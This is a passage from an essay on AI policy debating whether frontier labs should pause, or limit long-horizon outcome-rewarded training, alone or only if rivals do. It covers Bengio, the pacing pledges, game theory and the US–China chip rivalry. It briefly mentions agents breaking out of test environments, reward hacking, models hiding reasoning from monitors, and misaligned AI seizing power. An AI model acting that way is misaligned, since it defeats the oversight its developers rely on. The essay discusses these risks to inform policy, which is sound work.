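This argument also depends on consequences, since other developers will carry on as before if the warning changes no government's policy. Irving tries to limit what a company would lose in that case. Under his plan for a unilateral pause, the company defines the pause to suit its own teams, invites others to join, and resumes training if they do not. He accuses Alexander of attacking a much cruder plan. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls for a unilateral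 pause at national level as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. The option to resume limits the losses from such a pause, but it also makes the pause a weaker signal.

### Bengio's call to leave

In a letter on 8 October 2026, Bengio asked staff who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. He admits that for years he told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that someone else would fix them, which he now calls motivated reasoning. He thinks that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with their employers' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the claim that the United States must win because China would be worse, as he thinks neither country and none of the companies is ready to build AI safely. Two weeks before the letter, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech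 at the UN Security Council*, he said that companies admit their products could be catastrophic, offer no convincing technical solution, and describe themselves as locked in a race.

Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all better access to information and resources. Alexander thinks worried staff should not have to quit regardless of their role or employer. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, makes the practical case against resigning from safety jobs. He argues that plenty of talented engineers want these jobs, so someone equally able who doesn't care about human extinction will take the post. He wants safety researchers to state in advance what would make them quit, because resigning at that point, preferably with colleagues, would have more influence than refusing the job at the start.

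Halberstadt's argument is strongest for the safety jobs he has in mind, because a safety researcher who worries about extinction may choose different problems from one who doesn't. That difference matters much less for someone whose job is to make models more capable, as Coxon's was. The argument is also in tension with the case for staying at the frontier. If companies can replace good researchers so easily, a careful developer has less reason to fear that restraint will drive its staff away.

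Bengio has an interest too, as he runs an organisation that is hiring, and his letter asks readers to join it or others like it. CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition* quotes him at a summit in Copenhagen in 2026 saying that companies that don't do the same as their rivals will disappear, and that common rules are the only way around this. He also doubts that enough regulation will come in time. His letter is therefore a stronger case for individuals to stop taking part than for one company to expect others to copy its restraint.

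### LawZero, a developer outside the race

LawZero, Bengio's non-profit in Montreal, has chosen to develop AI that is not an agent. Its system, Scientist AI, is meant to judge what is true without having goals of its own. Commercial models learn largely by imitating people, but LawZero builds Scientist AI on statements that are demonstrably true or false. The World Economic Forum's *LawZero* lists three uses for the system: speeding up science, overseeing AI agents, and improving people's understanding of AI risks and how to avoid them.

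LawZero has grown quickly from a small base. It launched in June 2025 with $30 million (PYMNTS, *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*). In February 2026 the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to support it (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). By July it had about 40 staff, expected to reach 100 within a year, and had the Gates Foundation as a backer (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). On 16 September Canada and Germany promised it 300 million Canadian dollars, which will help pay for a Berlin office and computing power in Canada (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). LawZero's own announcement (2026) says "up to" that amount. Bengio puts it at more than 200 million, evidently in US dollars, and says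 there is a plan to raise billions. Anthropic's public offering raised nearly 400 times what the two governments promised LawZero.

The technical results are much more limited. In June, Bengio and colleagues argued in a paper that the design makes a model honest about what it knows, but LawZero does not appear to have shown how Scientist AI performs against frontier models. For now, it plans to build a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. Patriquin reports that LawZero's managers had not yet decided what the eventual product would be, though one thought it might be an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude.

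LawZero shows that governments will pay for some work outside the race. It is little evidence of what a frontier developer would lose by giving up outcome-rewarded training, because LawZero had no business that depended on that training. Its guardrail would also run on agents that other companies continue to train. If the guardrail worked well, it could make those agents easier to release without slowing the race.

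Bengio now thinks he can turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a summary of an interview with him, reports that he expects the new design to cost no more than present ones and perhaps to be more capable. If he is right, a company could give up long-horizon outcome-rewarded training and still sell agents. Critics doubt that the guarantees would hold so well in practice, and warn that the design may arrive too late to matter.

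### Whether weaker models are an advantage

Until such a design exists, a developer that gives up the training will probably have weaker models. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* treats this as a reason to give it up. The post objects to what it calls open-ended reinforcement learning, which makes a model more capable by rewarding it for solving hard problems. It accepts training on human preferences and software that links many calls to a language model into a larger system. A model that only imitates human writing is under little pressure to become more capable than people. In the comments, the post's author argues that the first priority should be to stay below a dangerous level of capability, and that society could enjoy most of the benefits of existing AI without going further.

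One commenter agreed about the danger but saw almost no chance that humanity would stop at pure language models. He wrote that people want systems that do their work for them and would build agents illegally or abroad if they had to. The post's author said a ban would be very hard to achieve, but wanted to establish which path was safer before asking what was politically possible.

The commenter's forecast has held up so far, since frontier developers now train agents with reinforcement learning on tasks that last for days. But he was predicting what humanity would do, and a single company can agree with him and still refuse to train this way. Losing customers would defeat the company's purpose if it wanted to influence the industry, but would matter much less if it only wanted to avoid building something dangerous itself. The safety benefit to everyone else depends on what rivals do, because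 people who want a stronger agent can buy one from another company.

Another commenter questioned whether giving up the training would make even the company's own models safer. He suggested that, at the same level of ability, a smaller model trained with reinforcement learning does more of its reasoning in written steps that people can inspect, while a larger model trained without it does more internally. Others in the thread replied that the written steps may not reflect the real reasoning. The post's author rejected the comparison at equal ability because he wanted AI to stay less capable. If the commenter is right, a company that gave up reinforcement learning and made up for the lost ability with a bigger model could end up with a system that is harder to check, so it would have to accept a weaker model to get the safety benefit.

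## The argument for stopping only if rivals do

Conditional restraint appeals to people who think that stopping alone achieves too little and that carrying on at full speed is too dangerous. A developer loses nothing if its rivals refuse to limit their training, because it carries on as before, and if they agree, none of them gains customers or staff at its expense. But someone has to decide when the limit starts and ends, check that every company keeps to it, and settle disputes.

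The promise makes sense only if companies would rather slow down together than race. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that they might, because the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the other will. People often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, the risk of human extinction is 50% if country A builds superintelligence first, 60% if B does, and 10% if both go slowly.

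As an invented example, suppose A values extinction at 0, a surviving world that A leads at 1, one that B leads at 0.5, and one that they share at 0.75. Assume also that if both race, each is equally likely to win. The table shows what A can expect.

| | B races | B goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A goes slowly | 0.20 | 0.675 |

A should race if B races and go slowly if B goes slowly. But if going slowly helped less than Carlsmith supposes, and cut the risk only to 40%, a shared slowdown would be worth 0.45 to A, and A would race even if B went slowly. Carlsmith accepts that a player who doubts the danger may race whatever the others do.

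### What the companies promised

In *When AI builds itself*, published by the Anthropic Institute on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described Anthropic's progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. They wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that rival frontier companies could be shown to have done the same. This expectation applies only once there are systems that can check compliance worldwide and catch anyone who secretly carries on. The firm commitment was that the Institute would do research and help to build those systems.

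In July, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,171 signatories on 29 July, and Clark's newsletter later reported about 1,337. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among them, but all signed as individuals, and the statement did not commit any company to slowing down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he would like developers to start designing mechanisms for pacing development before the government gets involved.

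OpenAI's chief scientist has promised restraint without requiring it of rivals. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", where scaling means training with more computing power. He didn't say what would make this necessary. He also wrote that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, which he wants authorities to make mandatory. OpenAI had released its GPT-6 Astra model three days earlier (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that, in a companion post, the company said it was running more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025.

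On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that this needs the whole industry and, for some forms of coordination, government support.
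- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

The evaluators were the only commitment. Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of three rival developers replied the same day. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed work. Musk and Hassabis promised nothing specific in these replies. Altman pledged that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds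 Good Evaluators*). *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) quoted him as saying that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, refused to join. He argued that competition and market forces would push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He also cited legal liability, and plaintiffs suing four of Meta's rivals under antitrust law now make a similar argument (Constantin, 2026, *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*).

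### What they have done since

Anthropic has given outsiders more access than any other developer has. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions are awkward for a conditional promise, because those developers are the ones who need convincing that Anthropic has slowed down, and they would have to take METR's word for it.

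OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI do not appear to have announced any delay to their training since September.

So far, the delays that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced have been unilateral rather than part of a bargain. Meta has made a bargain harder to reach by catching up with the leaders, as Forlini (2026) reported in October in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*. Forlini concluded that this had ended any hope of pacing, which goes too far if the others would slow down without Meta. It is unclear from Anthropic's June wording whether every frontier developer has to take part, but a company that fears losing its lead is unlikely to ignore a competitor of Meta's size.

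On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' progress on abilities that matter for AI research had not slowed. This is little evidence of whether the September statements changed anything, because developers had probably started work on many of those models before the statements.

### When a joint limit would start and end

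Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it doesn't propose answers in its June essay. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have designed a scheme that specifies these things. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes it as the most developed proposal. Under the scheme, frontier models are tested for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume once their models meet agreed safety thresholds. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead warns that the features that would make a pause effective could also help to prove an illegal agreement between competitors.

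For long-horizon outcome-rewarded training, the trigger could be an agent breaking out of a test environment to finish its task. Every company in the scheme would then cap its training episodes at, say, 100 actions, and could lift the cap once its agents stopped breaking out. But a developer could train its agents on similar tests until they passed, without removing the tendency to break out. Anthropic's biology tests failed to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and Kinniment and colleagues find that the capabilities they track are getting harder to measure. A limit with a fixed end date would avoid disputes over test results, but it would end whether or not the agents had become safer.

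Companies may also disagree about whose failures should require them to stop. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a careful developer has to stop work when a careless one's model fails, if its own model is similar enough. That protects the public if the models share a flaw, but the careful developer may have to stop over a flaw its own model doesn't have.

### Whether one training method would be easier to agree on

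The June, July and September statements are about the pace of AI capabilities and don't propose limits on outcome rewards or on the length of training episodes. Carlsmith points out that restraint can also mean steering, for example towards AI systems that are less agentic or have more short-sighted goals. He expects this to involve harder trade-offs than some of its supporters hope.

A company should lose less from a limit on one method than from a general slowdown. It could keep training larger models, improve its chatbots and sell agents for shorter tasks. It would also have less to fear from a cheating rival if the method gives the rival only a modest advantage. But if long-horizon training is what makes agents valuable, rivals would be tempted to cheat nearly as much as under a general slowdown.

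Developers would find it harder to agree on what to limit. They already say they favour a slower pace, but they have not agreed that outcome rewards are the problem, and OpenAI's approach to safety partly relies on them. Pachocki explains that OpenAI rewards the results of a model's written reasoning and tries not to train on the reasoning itself. The model then has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, and the company can look for them there. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* claims nearly the opposite, that rewarding results encourages hidden reasoning. Pachocki concedes that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring written reasoning, partly because models now mix it with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise.

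This disagreement matters most for a rule that requires process rewards, because a company might apply them to the reasoning and make it less honest. MONA scores actions, so OpenAI could in principle use it without scoring the reasoning. A cap on episode length would not affect OpenAI's rule, so it is the easiest of these limits to agree on, but it could still interfere with OpenAI's plans. Pachocki writes that the company is focusing on automated AI research because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and an automated researcher would presumably need training on long tasks.

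Compliance would also be harder to check. Outsiders can look for the chips and electricity that a large training run needs, but a run with short episodes can use as much of both as one with long episodes. An evaluator would need access to the company's training records to tell them apart.

### How joint restraint can fail or do harm

Carlsmith supports building the ability to slow down, but he thinks a slowdown could fail because participants might cheat in secret or withdraw when it suits them, and some developers might never join. Even if governments controlled the chip supply, better algorithms would let an outsider do more with fewer chips. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would catch up with the paused leaders in a little over two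 years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, when fewer people can run experiments, or faster if AI automates the research. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition of countries could probably sustain a pause for at least a few years, but he doubts that it could last for decades.

Restarting training after a pause is a separate problem. Within one country, a regulator can study a company's confidential methods and decide whether its next model is safe enough to build. An international body would need the same information, and governments would expect its staff to leak it to their rivals. Leaks would give any secret project the leaders' best ideas and shorten the time the pause could safely last.

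Of the possible harms, Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. If countries merge their AI projects, or one country uses military dominance to enforce the limit, whoever is in charge could abuse their power. Checking that nobody anywhere is improving algorithms could require frightening levels of surveillance. A slowdown might also cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states, or provoke a political backlash without making AI much safer. Delay would also postpone the benefits of safe and very capable AI, which might prevent deaths from disease and other catastrophes. He roughly estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

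Most of these dangers apply less to a few American companies that cap the length of their training episodes for a year. Such a cap needs no world authority, and the companies can lift it if it goes badly. But Carlsmith's doubts about monitoring still apply fully, because a training method is itself an algorithm.

### Whether a conditional promise is cheap

A promise costs little if its condition will probably never be met. If a slowdown would cost a company $10 billion and there is a 2% chance that its rivals will join, the expected cost of promising one is $200 million, and the company gets the good publicity immediately. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic called for an industry-wide pause just as it was preparing to go public. Tom's Hardware discussed the promise under the heading "No, you hang up first", and Alex Amadori and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI published a post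 called *Anthropic did not call for a pause*. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, described Anthropic's conditions as an extremely complex process of arms control. By mid-September, China had dismissed pacing as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they didn't, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Anthropic's six-week delay in November partly meets that challenge, though it is far short of a pause.

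Even a non-binding promise can be useful in a stag hunt, because what each player does depends on what it expects from the other. With the values in the table, A should go slowly if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that B will. A promise that raised A's estimate from 30% to 50% would change its decision. But B does better racing against a slow rival than a fast one, so it has a reason to make that promise even if it intends to race, and A can't learn much from the promise alone.

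It can learn more from what B does to bring about the bargain. A company that wants such a bargain has good reason to let evaluators see its training and to help build ways to check other companies' training. It could also publish the exact trigger and end date it would accept, so that a rival could agree to them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such terms.

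## National rivalry and the argument against any restraint

Some American politicians would oppose a slowdown even if every American developer agreed to it, because Chinese developers would carry on. The day after Amodei published his September essay, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States led China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also quoted Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who wanted some guardrails but said that losing the edge to China would threaten national security. In May, Trump had called off an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it. According to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026), he worried that it could weaken the American lead.

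Opponents of any restraint argue that AI will soon be a main source of military and economic power, so the country with the best AI could dominate the others. In their view, an authoritarian government would use that position to repress its own people and coerce its neighbours. They expect Chinese developers to keep improving their models whatever American developers do, and conclude that any American restraint brings a Chinese lead closer.

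People who argue this way object much less when one company holds back by itself. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down, and wrote that he would support companies that did so because their unreleased models frightened them. The White House science adviser likewise told companies that they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous, according to *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026). In June 2026 the administration itself used export control law to ban two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks, because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The national argument is therefore mainly against rules and joint slowdowns that would bind every American developer.

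### Why people fear an authoritarian lead

Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but he shares much of this reasoning. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could set 10 million of them to military strategy, 10 million to designing weapons and 10 million to analysing intelligence. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

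Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) applies this to China. It argues that authoritarian rule has always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. The Chinese government already uses AI to censor speech, and in Xinjiang it has combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Its military has used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

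Chinese developers also appear to take fewer precautions. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, which means anyone can download them, run them and remove their safeguards. These comparisons support the premise that some rivals are less careful, but they concern misuse by people and provide little evidence about whether Chinese agents are more likely to cheat or seek power.

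Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Chinese companies win customers worldwide with cheap, adequate systems. Anthropic prefers the first partly because it expects a close race to push companies in both countries to release models with fewer safety precautions and to make governments reluctant to regulate.

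This argument supports slowing China down more than it supports training American models as fast as possible. A country with a longer lead can exercise more restraint, provided that its developers are willing to give up some of the lead for safety. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which would weaken its Chinese competitors and protect its models from copying.

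The evidence for Chinese repression and military use is much stronger than the evidence that a short lead would be decisive. Amodei's comparison of the lagging side to swordsmen assumes a three-year gap. Anthropic itself says that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest. On that view, losing a few months to caution would matter, but the country that lost them could catch up.

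### How far behind Chinese developers are

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. The estimates are based on released models, so they miss any stronger ones that a company keeps for its own use.

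The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a smaller gap than the one between them and China. If Anthropic or OpenAI gave up long-horizon outcome-rewarded training and fell behind, the company that overtook it would most likely be American. One developer's restraint could give China the lead only if the other American developers also held back, or if that developer had been the only one keeping the United States ahead.

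The effect of a limit on all American developers depends on how much it slows them. Suppose that Chinese developers are seven months behind and keep improving at their present pace. If every American developer stopped, the Chinese developers would catch up in seven months. If the American developers all continued at half speed, it would take 14 months. If giving up one training method slowed them by a tenth, it would take almost six years.

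Nobody has measured that last disadvantage, and it might not be slower progress. If long-horizon training makes agents useful, Chinese companies that kept using it could soon sell better agents while still trailing in other respects. But Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so they might slow down too.

### Chips and the November rule

China's main weakness is computing power. In a forecast that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese manufacturers cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and they struggle to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. By one estimate that Anthropic cites, American companies would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if the United States tightened its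 restrictions.

A gap of only several months in the quality of models is surprising with so large a gap in chips. Anthropic credits Chinese developers' talent and three ways around American controls:

- Smugglers bring chips into China. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.
- Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia, which was legal because the controls covered sales of chips and not remote use.
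- They train their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic says that some have set up thousands of fraudulent accounts to do so.

A new American rule is meant to close the second of these. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in November 2026 that sellers now need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to see its effect in new models. The best indication so far comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The Business Times that month. They said Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all foreign computing power.

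If that happened to all Chinese developers, it would do far more for the American lead than a few months of faster training. It would also weaken the claim that holding back is too risky for American companies. But some restricted goods get past the controls, and the United States has not applied them consistently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that it has repeatedly loosened them, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to catch up if it believed a small lead would decide the world's future.

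### Customers can already switch

Some American companies are adopting Chinese models before those models have caught up with American ones. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that both start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, and gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the companies like these models because they work well, cost little and are easy to customise. The chairs want to keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years.

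This supports the fear that a developer whose agents get worse would lose customers, some of them to Chinese developers. It also shows that many customers chose models several months behind the frontier because of price and convenience. A developer that gave up some performance might therefore keep many of its customers by charging less, though it would have less money for research. In May, Anthropic noted that businesses were still slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than the leading closed ones. The customers most likely to leave are probably those who pay for agents to do long and difficult jobs, since they have the most to gain from long-horizon training.

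### A recipe that everyone has

No American developer can keep outcome-rewarded training from its rivals, because the Chinese company DeepSeek has already published a working recipe. *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, describes how the company used hardly any human examples to train a model to reason. The company gave its existing language model, DeepSeek-V3, mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem. A simple program rewarded correct answers and gave a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The algorithm then compared the answers in each group, much as in the rule described earlier.

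The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, though nobody had shown it how to reason through the problems. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps, but gave this up because steps were hard to define and judge, and because using a model to score them encourages reward hacking. For the finished R1 model, the company added some written examples and further rounds of training to make the reasoning easier to read, and then released the weights.

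The training was cheap. DeepSeek put its cost at $294,000, using 512 Nvidia chips, in the version of the paper that Nature published in September 2025. The company had earlier said that training DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.6 million. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments, but many companies and universities could afford the second stage of training once they had a base model.

R1 learned to write long answers rather than carry out long series of actions, but Chinese developers soon extended the method to such tasks. In June 2025 Moonshot described Kimi-Researcher, a search agent that averaged 23 steps per task and learned from whether its final answer was correct. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, published in December 2025, reported training on more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 difficult prompts, with outcome rewards for the agent tasks. DeepSeek used more than a tenth as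 much computing power for this and the other later stages of training as for pre-training. In early 2026 Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to divide a job among up to 100 helper agents working at once.

Agents are harder to train cheaply than R1 was. Developers have to build realistic environments, and an episode can use more than thirty times as many tokens as a long mathematics answer. American chip controls will therefore probably restrict long-horizon training more than they restricted R1's training. But Chinese developers already know the method, and better algorithms will make it cheaper.

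Rivals can also use distillation to skip much of the reinforcement learning. In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect such copying. In September, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressive and malicious distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique.

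Because the method has spread, an American company that gives it up cannot stop others from using it, and mostly reduces the danger from its own models. But giving it up would not provide China with a method it lacks. If Chinese developers distil the best American agents, each improvement in those agents also helps them, so an American company that stopped making such agents would remove one source of help.

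### The reply in *Against racing to AGI*

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is bad even for a country that cares only about itself. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. A country races if its main aim in AI policy is to build AGI before anyone else. The two philosophers say the case for racing assumes that AGI could come soon, that the winner could dominate the world, that a country's security depends on who wins, and that a rival is racing or will race.

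They begin by accepting all of this and listing the dangers. Misaligned AI could seize power. Whoever controls an obedient AI could misuse it. A country that feared losing might start a war, rapid change could make institutions collapse, and competition could lead people to hand ever more decisions to AI. Solving alignment removes only the first of these dangers. Some of the others need laws and treaties, and legislatures and diplomats cannot work much faster just because AI does.

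Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Suppose racing doubles the speed of development, so that a more capable generation of models arrives after six months instead of 12. Over five generations, researchers would have 30 months to study the models instead of 60. Without racing, they could use the extra time to investigate questions such as how well MONA works on a real code base.

Supporters of racing reply with Amodei's point about studying capable models, and add that AI can increasingly do the research. This is a good argument against stopping too early, but it doesn't show that spending less time at each level of capability is harmless. If AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, the loss could be small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to lead both people and AI systems to work on making models more capable instead. They also say that much safety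 research tests whether a model is too dangerous to build or release, and that such tests achieve little if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails.

The philosophers then question how much winning the race is worth. A small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, and a large one is hard to get when the rival can steal models, distil them or sabotage data centres. They show the effect of their arguments in a series of two-country matrices. The table gives the value of each outcome to country A, and B's values mirror them.

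| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only A races | Only B races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the bottom row is a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying much on the numbers beyond their order.

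Only the last change, in which cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, gives A a reason to hold back. In the third row, A does just as well by racing as by holding back if B holds back, and better by racing if B races. In the bottom row, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will. If B is certain to race, A should race in every row.

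The philosophers decline to say what a country should do in that case, the one that worries the Trump administration. They think it is unrealistic because no rival is certain to race and a country's own behaviour affects its rival's. They also note that human extinction might be far worse than a rival's dominance. If the value of both countries racing fell below 0, the bottom row would favour holding back whatever B did. The disagreement is therefore partly about how likely a race is to end in catastrophe, and someone who thinks that risk is tiny has little reason to accept the final matrix.

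Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour cooperation to make a rival less likely to race, with checks and penalties so that the cooperation does not depend on trust. They are less sure about threatening to sabotage a rival's most advanced AI projects. Such threats might gain time, but they could also lead to missile strikes on data centres and then to nuclear war.

In an October 2026 follow-up with Matthew Rendall, they consider the argument that a country should race to build up a lead and then use it to work on safety. They doubt that the United States would use a lead that way, since the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator in the United States. A close race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

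The argument is about countries, and a company that gave up one training method would not determine whether its country was racing. The argument still matters to that company because it challenges the claim that faster American development is always good for American security.

### What Chinese officials and developers say

Chinese officials treated Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold their country back. In it, he had asked the US government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quoted Lizzi Lee of the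 Asia Society Policy Institute, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power. Amodei answers that a lead gives democracies bargaining power. A lead may do that, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to treat any proposed slowdown as a trap.

State media made a similar complaint about American motives. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argued that US AI companies wanted to protect their dominance, and noted that they were still adding computing power and releasing new models. Chinese experts quoted in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China.

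Others rejected a slowdown because they think China needs to develop faster. Gao Wen, who directs a national laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". He wanted rules to make AI trustworthy without holding back the technology, according to Faisal (2026) in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

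Chinese leaders and experts also express concern about AI safety. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework to govern AI, and the head of China's state security ministry wants faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI's risks. Anthropic says that a growing number of Chinese researchers and policy experts worry about safety, although this has not yet brought Chinese companies' practices up to American standards.

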